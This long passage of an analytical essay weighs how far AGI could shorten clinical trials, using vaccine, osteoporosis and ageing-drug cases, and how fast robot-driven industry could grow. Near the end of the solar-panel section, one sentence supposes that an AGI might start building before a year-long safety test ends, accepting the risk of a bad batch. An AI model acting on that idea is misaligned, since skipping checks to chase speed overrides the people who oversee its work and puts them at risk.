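A model could in principle give as much reassurance about a drug's safety as a trial in thousands of volunteers. For example, 10 of 100 new drugs might each cause a serious harm in 1 patient in 10,000. If a model catches nine of the 10 and correctly clears all 90 safe drugs, one of the 91 cleared drugs is dangerous, so the chance that a cleared drug is dangerous has dropped from 10% to about 1%. To get the same reassurance from a trial, a company would need to test the drug on about 23,000 people and find no cases of the harm.

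The rule of three also applies to checking whether the model catches nine out of ten harmful drugs. If a model identifies 30 harmful drugs and misses none, its true miss rate could still be 10%. To show that the miss rate is below 1%, it would have to identify 300 harmful drugs without missing any. The people checking it must also already know that these drugs are harmful, and they mostly know because patients got hurt.

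For liver damage this is feasible, because medicine has a long list of drugs that injure the liver. For a new type of drug there may be no such list. TGN1412 was the first of its kind to reach people, and the London doctors could have learned little about it from a model with an excellent record on ordinary antibodies. So a regulator could reasonably ask for fewer volunteers when a drug closely resembles those whose effects a model has predicted accurately, but should be slow to do so when it doesn't. Unfortunately, the most valuable new drugs often don't resemble them.

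A model could also reduce the number of people a trial needs by identifying who is at risk. Suppose the harm that affects 1 person in 10,000 occurs only in people with a gene variant that 1 person in 100 carries. The risk among carriers is then 1 in 100, and a trial could rule it out with 300 carriers instead of 30,000 people chosen at random. If the model predicts that the harm is likely, doctors should keep carriers off the drug instead of recruiting them. They already do this with the HIV drug abacavir, which can cause a dangerous allergic reaction in people with one variant, so patients have a genetic test first. Researchers found that variant by comparing patients who had reacted badly with those who had not.

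## How long a trial must last: COVID-19 vaccines and osteoporosis drugs

Once doctors know a drug is reasonably safe, they still have to find out whether it works, which is often the slowest part. People who expect much faster trials usually point to the COVID-19 vaccines. Moderna's vaccine reached the public in under a year. Its messenger RNA (mRNA) carries instructions for the spike protein on the virus's surface. The body's cells make the protein, and the immune system learns to recognise it.

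| Step | Date in 2020 | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese scientists publish the virus's genetic sequence | 11 January | – |
| Moderna and American government scientists settle the vaccine's sequence | 13 January | 2 |
| Moderna's factory delivers the first batch | 24 February | 42 |
| First volunteer in phase 1 | 16 March | 21 |
| First volunteer in phase 3 | 27 July | 133 |
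| Last day of data for the first result on protection | 7 November | 103 |
| Moderna applies for emergency authorisation | 30 November | 23 |
| The FDA authorises the vaccine | 18 December | 18 |

Design took two of the 342 days. An AGI that designed the vaccine instantly would have brought authorisation forward from 18 to 16 December. The 277 days from the first volunteer to authorisation made up 81% of the total.

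### Why it was so fast

Those two days of design came after years of preparation. Since December 2015, Moderna had tested mRNA vaccines in nine trials with more than 2,000 volunteers. Researchers had also learned from MERS, a related virus, how to lock the spike protein into the shape it has before the virus infects a cell. According to Scientific American, James Hildreth, an immunologist on the FDA's advisory panel, called the speed a testament to such advances. The 42-day figure for the first batch comes from *Moderna Timeline* by Flagship Pioneering, the investment firm that founded Moderna. The company could make the batch that quickly only because it already had a factory.

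Money helped too. By the day of authorisation the American government had ordered 200 million doses, according to Moderna (2020). The company later told the House Energy and Commerce Committee (2021) that it had delivered 17.8 million doses by the end of 2020, less than two weeks after authorisation. It must have made many of them before it knew whether the FDA would authorise the vaccine.

The trial stages also overlapped. FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization (EUA) for an Unapproved Product Review Memorandum* (2020) lists Moderna's phase 1, 2 and 3 trials as all still running when the company applied for authorization. Drug companies usually wait for phase 2 results before they pay for phase 3, because most drugs fail in phase 2.

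Finally, many people were catching the virus. Moderna enrolled over 30,000 people between late July and late October, NEJM Journal Watch reports, and gave half of them a placebo. An illness counted only if it began at least 14 days after the second dose, so no case could count before 7 September. By 7 November the trial had 95 cases, 5 of them in the vaccine group. Two weeks later it had 196, with 11 in the vaccine group, so the vaccine had prevented about 94% of cases. More than half of the cases came in those last two weeks, partly because illnesses among people who enrolled late had begun to count and partly because infections were rising across the country.

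More money would not have eliminated all of the waiting. Participants received their doses 28 days apart. The FDA also wanted at least half of them to have been in the trial for two months after the second dose, because side effects plausibly linked to a vaccine generally start within six weeks and early protection might fade.

The dose interval and the follow-up together take about 88 days. If all 30,000 people had joined on 27 July, they would have reached the two-month mark on about 23 October. The trial actually reached it around 21 November, so instant recruitment would have saved roughly a month if enough people had fallen ill by October.

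Amodei says the mRNA vaccines took nine months and thinks they arguably should have taken about two. The nine months run from Moderna's first trial volunteer to authorisation, so a two-month schedule would have put authorisation in mid-May 2020. By then the FDA would have had little evidence beyond safety reports and antibody levels from a small phase 1 trial. Authorising a vaccine on that evidence might have been right, given how many people died that year, but governments could have made that choice without AI.

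### Waiting for people to fall ill

Moderna planned its main analysis for when 151 participants had developed COVID-19, whenever that happened. The wait in such a trial is:

months of waiting = cases needed ÷ (participants × average monthly risk)

A hypothetical trial has 30,000 participants, half of whom get a vaccine that prevents 90% of cases. If 0.5% of the placebo group fall ill each month, there are 75 cases a month in that group and 7.5 in the vaccine group, or 82.5 in total. The trial reaches 151 cases in 1.8 months. If the disease were ten times rarer, the trial would have 8.25 cases a month and take 18 months to reach 151. To reach 151 cases in 1.8 months, it would then need 300,000 participants.

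Once the Zika epidemic had faded, vaccine developers could not count on enough infections to test their candidates. It had already faded by 2019, when Moderna's candidate received a fast-track designation from the FDA.

The number of cases needed depends on how well the vaccine works. The FDA wanted strong evidence that a COVID-19 vaccine prevented more than 30% of cases. To have a 90% chance of passing that test, a trial needs about 150 cases if the vaccine prevents 60% of them, but only about 20 if it prevents 90%. A perfect vaccine could pass with seven cases, all in the placebo group, because a vaccine that prevented only 30% of cases would have just a 2.4% chance of producing that result.

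| Monthly risk without the vaccine | Wait for 151 cases | Wait for 20 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.8 months | 1 week |
| 0.05% | 18 months | 2.4 months |
| 0.005% | 15 years | 2 years |

A company can use this advantage either to finish sooner or to recruit fewer people. But a better vaccine doesn't make anyone in the placebo group fall ill sooner, and it slightly slows the collection of cases because hardly anyone in the vaccinated half falls ill. In the bottom row, it takes two years to show that even an excellent vaccine works.

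Moderna's trial also shows that a large effect can do little to shorten a trial once cases are coming in quickly. By 7 November it had recorded 95 cases, far more than it needed to show that such a good vaccine worked. The two months of follow-up that the FDA required still had two weeks to go, so even a perfect vaccine could hardly have won authorisation sooner.

### Do better drugs mean shorter trials?

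Amodei thinks trials are slow mostly because researchers have to evaluate drugs that "barely work or ambiguously work". The average cancer drug, he writes, extends life by a few months and has serious side effects. Researchers need a huge trial to distinguish such a small benefit from chance, and regulators then have to decide whether the benefit is worth the harm. He expects drugs that work very well to take about a year from end to end. BIO (2021), the industry association, puts the average time from phase 1 to approval at 10.5 years.

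He returned to the subject in February 2026, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He worried that AI would discover so many drugs that the approval process would "get jammed up", and suggested that very effective drugs might not need all the rules written for drugs that barely work. He also speculated that trials might "take one year".

In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), the geneticist Ruxandra Teslo says that last remark confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. Better design can raise the chance that a drug works, but even a company that feels certain about its drug has to recruit a thousand patients at ten hospitals, ship the vials, satisfy the regulator and follow the patients until the outcome appears.

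She also argues that AI needs trials to become good at designing drugs. Large phase 3 trials mainly confirm whether a drug works, but researchers learn from small early trials how the drug and the disease behave in the human body. Most AI systems for drug development have been trained on data from cells and animals, which only imperfectly predict what happens in people, so better AI requires more data from trials. This is the kind of feedback loop the cascade claim needs, but each round includes a trial, which takes time.

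Teslo is right that confidence in a drug doesn't by itself make patients' outcomes appear sooner. But Amodei's argument in 2024 was mainly about the size of the benefit rather than the chance of success. A company that was almost certain its drug helped a little would still need a huge trial. A large benefit can shorten a trial a lot if the outcome is common, as the vaccine table shows. Teslo notes that researchers can stop a trial early when the benefit is overwhelming, though she doesn't regard this as a general solution.

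A higher chance of success can also save time by making it less risky to overlap the phases. Suppose that starting phase 3 before the phase 2 results arrive puts $300 million at risk. At the usual phase 2 success rate of 29%, the company would lose $213 million on average. If AI raised the rate to 90%, the average loss would fall to $30 million, and many more companies might take this risk, as Moderna did with help from governments.

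Neither effect gets every drug to one year, because some outcomes take longer than that to appear, however good the drug is. Teslo's main example is a disease with such slow outcomes.

### Osteoporosis

Osteoporosis makes bones break easily, mostly in women after menopause. According to Teslo, researchers have an unusually good animal model of the disease. A rat whose ovaries have been removed loses bone much as these women do, and its response to a drug predicts theirs. She writes that 83.7% of phase 3 trials in osteoporosis succeed, compared with 57.8% for all diseases.

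Better drug candidates do not seem to be enough to draw companies to osteoporosis. Teslo counts only two drugs in late-stage development. She blames the phase 3 trials, which typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years and cost $500 million to $1 billion. The trials are this large and long because their usual endpoint is fractures, which are rare even among people at high risk.

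The figures for trial size and length are fairly accurate. The FDA gives two to five years for trials of this type. *Proxy Praxis*, Teslo's longer case study for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, describes a 12-year programme by the drug company Merck that enrolled more than 16,000 women. The most recently approved drug, romosozumab, needed two trials with over 11,000 people in total. However, one of the two candidates the case study names as the most advanced was only in phase 2.

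Teslo gives no source for either success rate, but 57.8% agrees with the industry association's average. Her other figure is close to the 83% that Pharmaceutical Technology quotes from the data company GlobalData for postmenopausal osteoporosis. That is the share of drugs that go on from phase 3 to an application for approval. Only 62.5% of the drugs that get that far win approval, according to another Pharmaceutical Technology article quoting GlobalData.

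Multiplying the two gives a 52% chance of approval for an osteoporosis drug entering phase 3. The industry association's figures for all drugs give 53% (58% × 91%). On these numbers, the good animal model brings no advantage by the time of approval. This probably understates the model's value, since the figures come from different databases and 62.5%, which is exactly five out of eight, may describe very few drugs.

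Earlier failures also support this. The review *Novel bioactive compounds in the treatment of osteoporosis* reports that fewer than 15% of the candidates that entered phase 1 between 1990 and 2020 won approval. That could still be better than the average for all drugs, which the industry association puts at about 8%. Citeline's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (2024) gives a more recent rate of 6.7%. But 15% is far from the near-certainty that Teslo's example is supposed to illustrate, and investors may have stayed away partly because the drugs failed.

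Merck's drug, odanacatib, reduced fractures, but the company abandoned it after an analysis showed that it increased the risk of stroke. A rat model of bone loss is not designed to detect that risk.

The osteoporosis example also partly supports Amodei. According to the case study, Mary Bouxsein of Harvard Medical School argues that trials have to be so large partly because fairly good drugs already exist. A trial needs about 90 fractures to show that a new drug halves fractures compared with a placebo. It needs about 840 to show that a new drug prevents a fifth of the fractures that still occur with an existing drug. A much better drug would therefore need a much smaller trial, but its developers would still have to show that the protection lasted, because patients take these drugs for years.

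Long trials also influence which drugs companies try to develop. Citing a 2015 study by Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams, Teslo reports that blood cancers, where regulators mostly accept early measurements, attracted 112% more private research money than solid tumours. The two differ in other ways, so trial length may not explain the whole gap. But if Teslo is right about the incentive, AGI could produce plenty of promising drugs for slow diseases and companies would still prefer to test the ones for fast diseases.

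### Measuring something sooner

Researchers can measure a surrogate endpoint instead of waiting for fractures. This is a marker that changes early and that regulators accept as predicting the outcome that matters. Companies can win approval for a blood pressure drug by showing that it lowers blood pressure, without counting heart attacks. Healio's *Endpoints beyond fracture promise to facilitate shorter trials, new osteoporosis research* (2021) quotes a researcher who calls osteoporosis the outlier among chronic diseases and blames fluoride.

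Doctors once tried treating osteoporosis with fluoride because it makes bones denser. In a large trial, it raised bone density but did not reduce fractures. It had changed the bone's chemistry and made it more brittle. From the mid-1990s, companies had to show that new osteoporosis drugs prevented fractures.

On 19 December 2025 the FDA again accepted bone density as an endpoint, so companies can now use the change in hip bone density after 24 months in phase 3 trials for postmenopausal women with osteoporosis (FDA, 2025). Teslo's case study had estimated that trials would need 500 to 1,000 patients and less than 18 months, but this endpoint takes 24 months to measure. Compared with a three-to-five-year trial, it saves one to three years. It also cuts the number of patients by a factor of ten or more, so the saving in money is much larger than the saving in time. In *FDA Qualifies First Surrogate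 Endpoint*, from the American bone research society ASBMR, Bouxsein says only that trials will be "perhaps quicker".

In 2013, Bouxsein and her colleagues had started the project that led to this decision. Doctors had been measuring bone density since the 1980s, and drug companies had already run the trials, so nobody needed to collect new data. The team spent about five years finding the records and negotiating with their owners. It then spent seven more with the FDA, which missed its January 2025 deadline by eleven months. The project cost about $2 million.

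AGI could have helped a great deal with the first five years. One of the project's leaders said that hiring more staff to obtain and organise the data would have made it faster, and AGI would do that work very cheaply. Companies would still have had to agree to share their records. The seven years at the FDA were mostly spent on legal and administrative work, where AI could speed up the reading but couldn't make the decision.

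The team could show that bone density predicts fractures only because 52 earlier trials had followed 160,000 patients long enough for fractures to occur. For a disease without such trials, somebody has to run them first. As with AlphaFold, the result depended on data that had taken decades to collect.

The relationship is also good but imperfect. Across the trials, changes in density accounted for at least 65% of the variation in how well treatments prevented fractures, in the spine and elsewhere. The comparable figure for diastolic blood pressure and stroke is 58%. The result for hip fractures alone was weaker, because there were fewer of them. Erviti, Gorricho and colleagues (2017), in *Rethinking the Appraisal and Approval of Drugs for Fracture Prevention*, had argued that bone density isn't a reliable surrogate and that only outcomes patients notice can reveal a drug's benefits and harms.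 The larger analysis answers part of that criticism, at least for drugs that work like those already tested.

A drug that works in a new way could lead to the same mistake as fluoride. According to Teslo's case study, companies now have to test bone strength in animals first, which would have exposed the problem with fluoride. That is a good answer for fluoride, but AGI would presumably invent many drugs that act in new ways, and the same risk would have to be considered for each.

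Smaller trials are also worse at finding harms. Suppose a drug raises the share of patients who have a stroke from 1.5% to 2%. In a trial with 16,000 people, researchers would see about 120 strokes in one group and 160 in the other. With 1,000 people, they would see about 8 and 10, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A small trial would probably have missed a problem like odanacatib's.

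### Infecting volunteers on purpose

If a trial is slow because too few people catch the disease, researchers can deliberately infect volunteers. In *Safety, tolerability and viral kinetics during SARS-CoV-2 human challenge in young adults* (2022), Ben Killingley and colleagues describe putting the coronavirus into the noses of 36 healthy volunteers aged 18 to 29. About half became infected, and none became seriously ill.

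At that rate, a trial of a 90% effective vaccine could reach its 20 infections with about 70 volunteers within a few weeks. Regulators have accepted this kind of evidence before. In 2016 the FDA approved a cholera vaccine, Vaxchora, largely because it had protected volunteers who drank live cholera bacteria after being vaccinated.

But the first British volunteers received the coronavirus in March 2021, three months after Moderna's vaccine was authorised. The researchers first had to produce a clean stock of the virus, obtain ethical approval and find a dose that infected people without harming them. A government could do much of this work before the next pandemic, so law and ethics are the main limits on starting sooner. AI could help to choose the dose and the volunteers.

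Biology limits what such a trial can show. Mild infections in 70 young adults can't establish that a vaccine keeps 80-year-olds out of hospital, and 70 people are far too few to rule out rare side effects. The method also works only for diseases that researchers can start at will and end safely, which excludes osteoporosis because nobody can induce and cure it within a month.

### Telling the regulator instead of asking

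Teslo prefers to remove paperwork, starting with early trials. In Australia, most of these can begin once an ethics committee has approved the plan and the company has notified the regulator, which can inspect the trial or stop it. In the United States, the company needs an ethics board's approval and must also submit an application to the FDA. Teslo says Australian trials start giving drugs to patients about twice as fast, though her evidence is informal interviews with people in the industry.

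Saving two months on a single drug's 10.5-year path would make it only 1.02 times faster. The saving matters more if researchers want to learn from a series of small trials. Suppose a team runs six in a row, each taking three months to set up and three to carry out. The series takes three years. Halving the set-up time shortens it to 27 months, so the AI gets its data nine months sooner.

The limit here is legal, since the Australian system already exists and needs no new technology. Adopting that system would do little to shorten a phase 3 trial that has to follow people for years. An ethics committee might also miss something a regulator would have caught, so Teslo would let the FDA keep its power to intervene in risky cases, such as new gene therapies.

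### Drugs against ageing

Ageing combines most of these difficulties. Teslo thinks that proving an effect on lifespan or lasting health would mean following large numbers of people for decades. A commenter on her Asimov Press essay disagrees, arguing that if an AGI-designed drug left every patient perfectly healthy by every available measure within a few months, doctors probably wouldn't need 15 years of further studies.

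Both could be right about different kinds of drug. A drug that reversed ageing might noticeably restore an 80-year-old's strength, memory and kidney function, and a short trial would show it. If a drug only slowed or stopped ageing, people taking it would not improve, so doctors would have to wait for the untreated group to get worse.

An adult's risk of dying doubles roughly every eight years, and about 2% of 70-year-olds die each year. Suppose a drug that stops ageing completely were tested on 10,000 people aged 70, half of whom got a placebo. After one year, the placebo group's risk of dying would be only 9% higher than the treated group's, because that group would have aged by only one year. The trial would need between four and five years to have a 90% chance of detecting the difference in deaths. With 100,000 people, it would still need a little over two years. If the drug only halved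 the speed of ageing, a trial of 10,000 people would need about seven years.

These times are shorter than Teslo suggests, and a seven-year trial would just fit into Amodei's ten years if the drug were ready by the third year. But the calculation assumes very powerful drugs and people who are already old. Trials of weaker drugs, or in healthy 40-year-olds, could easily take decades. Even if each attempt takes four to seven years, a decade allows only one or two, and most drugs fail on the first.

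Amodei knows this, and he thinks the most important requirement may be a reliable marker of ageing that a drug can't improve without also improving health. Bone density didn't meet that requirement, because fluoride raised it without improving patients' health. AI could find hundreds of candidate markers in blood samples and medical records, and one of them might be very good. To check it the way Bouxsein's team checked bone density, researchers would need trials of treatments that slowed human ageing, with deaths or serious illnesses as the endpoint. No drug has yet been shown to slow ageing in people, so the first one would probably need a long trial that measured those outcomes directly.

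## Factories that build factories: would production costs collapse?

Manufacturing avoids the worst delays of medicine, because a company doesn't need to run a three-year clinical trial before it can sell a washing machine. Many people expect AGI to make goods extremely cheap. They argue that AI would take over office work, and robots controlled by AI would take over physical work. Because robots are manufactured goods, they could build more robots, along with the mines, factories and power plants that the new robots need. Output would then grow as fast as machines can copy themselves, rather than at the slower pace of the human workforce. As machines became plentiful, the price of a product would fall towards the cost of the energy, materials and land used to make it. The argument resembles the one for molecular manufacturing, but it needs only familiar kinds of machines.

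### How much of a price is wages?

Suppose a washing machine sells for $1,000, of which $230 goes to the manufacturer's wages, $550 to materials and parts, $50 to energy and $170 to capital, which here covers machines, buildings, land and profit. If robots did all the factory's work for free, the price could fall to $770.

That leaves out the wages paid by suppliers, who receive $600 for the materials, parts and energy. If they divide their revenue the same way, $138 of that $600 goes to wages and $360 to their own suppliers, who also pay wages out of it, and so on back to the mine.

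| Who no longer pays wages | Price of the washing machine |
|---|---|
| The factory | $770 |
| The factory and its suppliers | $632 |
| Their suppliers as well | $549 |
| Everyone, back to the mine | $425 |

I chose these figures to make the total realistic. Wages come to 57.5% of the price once we count every supplier. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses data in which labour received 58% of income in American private business in 2023. Free labour alone would therefore cut the price of a typical product by somewhat more than half. Customers would benefit greatly, but the price would still be far above that of the raw materials.

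For the price to fall much further, the machines also have to become cheaper. Suppose $30 of the factory's $170 pays for land and mineral rights, and the other $140 pays for machines and buildings that robots could make. If these fall in price along with the washing machine, and the same is true for every supplier, the new price p satisfies p = 0.74p + $30, which gives about $115. Most of the fall from $425 to $115 comes from machines lowering the price of other machines. People who predict a collapse in costs have this feedback in mind.

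The robots themselves would cost money. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder (2026), a physicist by training who works for the funder Coefficient Giving, assumes that a humanoid robot costs $30,000 to build and works nearly every hour of the year, doing work that would cost about $260,000 a year at $30 an hour. Binder calculates that the robot would pay for itself in about six weeks. If it lasts five years, it costs around 70 cents an hour plus a little electricity, so treating labour as free is a reasonable approximation, provided the robot can do the job.

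A bigger problem with the $115 is that it holds only if investors accept the same return as before. A machine's yearly cost is its price multiplied by the sum of its wear rate and the return its owner expects. With 10% wear and a 5% return, a $100 machine costs $15 a year. If robots halve its price to $50, but investors could earn 60% a year by building more robots instead, the machine costs $35 a year, more than twice as much as before.

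This may be why people who expect the fastest growth don't expect prices to fall immediately. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder predicts that physical goods would become more expensive at first, because investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers. Raising the whole world to the living standards of a wealthy American would also take more than ten times today's physical output. So the price of a washing machine might stay high for years even as the number of robots grew rapidly.

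### How fast could industry copy itself?

*How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an essay from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, describes three loops. In the first, AI improves the algorithms behind AI, so the same chips can run more or better AI workers. In the second, AI workers earn money, which pays for chips to run more AI workers. In the third, robots build more robots.

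The essay's most cautious claims are about the algorithm loop, which keeps going only if doubling the research effort at least doubles the quality of the algorithms. Estimates from past research don't settle whether it does. The evidence for the chip loop is better. Leading AI companies have increased their computing power by 3 to 4 times a year and their revenue by 4 to 5 times a year, so the extra chips have so far more than paid for themselves. This shows that the loop works while AI is a small part of the economy, but not how much customers would pay for the ten-billionth AI worker. According to the essay, demand for more thinking would eventually run out without robots.

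The robot loop rests on an ordinary economic idea called constant returns to scale. Twice as many workers with twice as many factories and tools can make about twice as many goods. Today an owner can double the factories but not the workers, so building more factories soon stops being worthwhile. A manufacturer that can also build robots to do the work doesn't have this problem.

According to 80,000 Hours, a general-purpose robot that costs less than $10,000 would make output grow by 30% a year in a standard growth model, doubling every 2.6 years. The figure comes from *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), in which Erdil and Besiroglu weigh nine counterarguments, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and conclude that explosive growth is plausible but that nobody should be very confident of it.

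80,000 Hours also describes GATE, an economic model from Epoch AI that starts with an AI able to do a tenth of all economically important tasks. With the standard settings, the economy doubles within five years, and after 15 years it is 30 times as large and growing by 50% a year.

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar (2025) popularised the term "industrial explosion" in an essay of that name for Forethought, a research institute in Oxford. They expect the explosion to happen in three stages. AI would first direct human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers, and the robots and their factories would copy themselves about once a year. Finally, molecular machines would copy themselves in days or weeks. The estimate of days or weeks relies partly on comparisons with living things, which are weak evidence about a technology nobody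 has built.

Binder reaches a similar figure for ordinary robots from more detailed data. He uses input-output tables, in which the American government records what each industry buys from every other. The calculation is simplest for a hypothetical economy whose only product is a machine that makes machines. If 100 machines build 90 new ones in a year while 10 wear out, the stock grows by 80%. Binder makes the same calculation for about 400 industries together, looking for the mix in which they all grow at the same rate. That mix contains fewer services and far more heavy industry, with machinery making up 17% of output instead of 1.1%.

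The table shows his results for plants that run around the clock with normal breaks for maintenance. Each row adds an obstacle to the ones above it.

| Assumption | Doubling time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free and all output goes into growth | 10 months | Measured: purchases, equipment, wear and plant use |
| Robots and computers cost money | 10.5 months | Guessed: robot price and computing power per worker |
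| Mining and energy need more equipment | 12 months | Partly measured, partly estimated |
| New equipment takes 1 month and buildings take 6 before they produce anything | 14 months | Guessed |
| People consume part of the output | 26 months | Guessed: how much they would save |

Even if robots and computing both cost ten times as much, the second row would rise from 10.5 to about 18 months, which is still extremely fast. But estimates of the computing power needed to match a human brain range over a factor of 10,000, so a tenfold margin doesn't cover them all. Energy matters more than these costs. An economy that replaced fossil fuels with solar power and batteries would need about a year and a half to double, before counting the delays and consumption in the last two rows.

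Binder's most important assumption, which isn't in the table, is that AI and robots can do every job in this industrial economy, including the ones nobody has automated yet. He also uses industry averages, which can hide a single scarce part. For example, only one company in the world makes the machines required to produce the most advanced chips. The table records dollars spent on machinery, but it doesn't show how long it would take robots to learn to build those machines.

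Today's economy also has the wrong factories for this kind of growth. Binder expects overall production to take several years to double after AGI arrives, partly because the machine tools for making robots are scarce. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. His doubling time of about a year applies to an economy that has already retooled.

Growth this fast would be unprecedented, but it wouldn't necessarily be a cascade. Binder deliberately assumes no new technology, so in his model the tenth doubling takes as long as the first.

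### Solar panels that last one year

The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* examines how far better technology could shorten the doubling time for energy. How fast an energy source can multiply is limited by how long it takes to produce the energy used to build it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, it needs ten days to produce enough energy to make another. Today's large solar installations take about a year to produce the energy used to build them.

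Most of the material in an ordinary solar panel is there to help it survive outdoors for 25 years. Binder's design would last only one year, because an industry that doubles every few weeks doesn't need panels that last longer. The light-absorbing layer can then be less than a thousandth of a millimetre thick, with films to keep out moisture. The design uses perovskites, crystals that absorb light well in thin layers, though nobody has yet deployed this type of cell on a large scale.

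With storage for the night and power lines of 1,000 km, the whole system generates as much energy as it took to build in about ten days. Binder then adds the energy used to build the smelters, factories and vehicles. For an old smelter, this energy is spread over decades of output, but in a fast-growing economy most smelters are new and have produced little so far. He also adds the time it takes to process materials and build the factories. The doubling time is then 16 days. His other designs, with shorter lines or no storage, have doubling times between 9 and 23 days. Adding up to twelve days of transport at every step still keeps all four designs at roughly a month or less.

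Doubling every 16 days, a one-gigawatt plant would grow to 18 terawatts, about as much power as the world uses now, in seven and a half months. Known reserves of caesium, which the thin cells contain, would run out at about 60 terawatts, less than two doublings later. Binder thinks cells without caesium should be possible.

The calculation is strongest where it uses measurements, such as the energy it takes to make a kilogram of aluminium or copper. Because the total is spread over many materials, an error in the figure for one of them won't change it much. The weaker inputs are the build times, which Binder works out from lists of materials, and the design itself, which he developed with help from Claude and which exists only on paper. He doesn't claim that the whole economy could double this fast. Robots and computer chips have much longer supply chains, and he says these would plausibly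 be slower.

Fixed time makes up very little of the 16-day doubling time, so slow experiments like those in the earlier cases would delay the growth without slowing it once it began. Somebody has to find out whether a thin panel survives a year of sun and rain, for example, and the most reliable test takes a year. In that time, an industry that doubled every 16 days could have doubled more than 22 times. An AGI would therefore have an enormous incentive to find a quicker test, or to start building before the test ended and accept the risk of a bad batch.

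### Weak links

Most economists expect nothing like this. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces the disagreement largely to the idea that making a product usually takes many different tasks, and the slowest holds up the others. Economists call these tasks complements. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti of Stanford call the slow ones weak links.

Imagine a workshop where 20 people each do one of the 20 steps in making a chair. AI then learns to do 19 of the steps instantly. If the last person keeps working at the same speed, the workshop makes no more chairs than before.

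Real tasks are usually a bit more flexible, because a business can partly make up for having less of one by using more of another. Jones and Tonetti describe this with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. If AI becomes infinitely good at tasks that account for a share s of all costs, and nothing else changes, then:

new output ÷ old output = (1 ÷ (1 − s)) raised to the power σ ÷ (1 − σ)

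Software accounts for about 2% of the economy, so infinitely productive software would raise output by less than 1%. If AI took over cognitive work that earns a third of all income, output would still rise by less than a fifth. Both estimates assume that σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.3, and they depend heavily on that value. If σ is 0.5, AI taking over the same cognitive work raises output by 50%, and if σ is 0.75, output more than triples.

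Binder has a good reply. In the workshop, the 19 people who lost their jobs can learn the last step. All 20 then do it, and the workshop makes 20 times as many chairs before it runs short of people again. He expects AI to have learned that step too by then. He also argues that when only one task holds up production, its wages rise, and so does the reward for automating it.

Jones and Tonetti would accept much of this. In their full model, workers do move between tasks, and businesses automate a task once a machine can do it more cheaply than a person. Automation also produces new ideas, which lead to more automation, so growth speeds up, but only slowly, because businesses have to automate the remaining tasks one after another. Jones (2026) writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that faster growth requires automating "the vast majority of the weak links", which delays the large gains.

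In the projection that continues the historical pattern, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. By 2060, income per person is 13% higher than it would be without any speed-up. In the other projection, machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth then starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and becomes explosive around 2060. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post responding to the paper, reports that growth in this projection reaches 13% by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30% by then, mainly because he thinks automation will come earlier.

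The real disagreement is probably about when, if ever, every task will be automated. Binder assumes that all industrial tasks are automated and calculates what follows, while Jones and Tonetti estimate how quickly automation will proceed and find explosive growth only after the last weak links are gone. Both could be right. If robots could do all industrial work in 2035, the slow automation that Jones and Tonetti project would not have happened. If one task in twenty still needed people for decades, Binder's economy would grow enormously and then slow down.

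The estimated pace of automation is also partly a guess. Jones and Tonetti have good data on output, capital and wages, but no statistical office records which tasks machines have taken over since 1950. They asked ChatGPT's research tool to estimate this, and they call the result a "heroic measurement". Using its estimates, they find that machines in American business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If machines actually took over tasks half as fast as estimated, that minimum drops to 0.1 points. The dates in the projections depend on this estimate, but the general idea of weak links doesn't.

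Neither side has shown which tasks would remain. The person who reposted Fin Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, complained similarly that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible "but say very little about its likelihood". I think that's fair, although most economists would not have expected a table of what industries such as steelmaking buy to show even that it is possible.

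### What software can tell us about factories

AI has changed programming more than any other trade, so programming is the best place to look for weak links today. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases rose by only 30%. Downloads didn't rise in proportion either, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026).

Under the formula for the ceiling on a speed-up, if AI made coding 2.8 times as fast and changed nothing else, releases would rise by 30% if coding had taken up about 36% of the work. Even instant coding would then raise releases by only 56%. This is a rough estimate, because more activity isn't the same as faster work, and some of the additional code may have been worth little. But it fits well with the economists' explanation that people still had to decide what to build, check that it worked and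 find people who wanted it.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) look at whether AI speeds up AI research enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They calculate that this would happen if a one-point rise on an index of AI capabilities made AI research at least 15% more productive. The figure has been around 9% since coding agents came out, so they judge that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough".

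In simplified terms, at 9% against a threshold of 15%, each gain leads to another about 60% as large. An initial gain of 10 points brings 6 more, then 3.6, then about 2.2, and the total approaches 25. The feedback more than doubles the original gain but eventually dies out. Above the threshold, each gain would be larger than the one before. Cunningham and colleagues say that the figure appears to be rising and that AI could cross the threshold in the near future. They call their estimate a back-of-the-envelope calculation, based on how much help AI engineers report getting.

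Even if AI research strongly accelerates itself, factories might improve much more slowly. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help to improve AI, from broad ones, which the rest of the economy needs. An AI can test a faster algorithm in minutes, so it may become superb at writing algorithms while learning much more slowly how to run a steelworks. They also describe an economic loop, in which AI raises output and the extra income pays for more chips and data. They think this loop is obviously operating inside AI companies already, but expect it to be slower than the one in AI research. They don't estimate its strength, which would take five more measurements.

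So software gives some evidence that weak links hold back gains, even in an industry that doesn't have to heat furnaces or pour concrete. They may limit gains even more in a factory, where a robot that works twice as fast still has to wait for a delivery.

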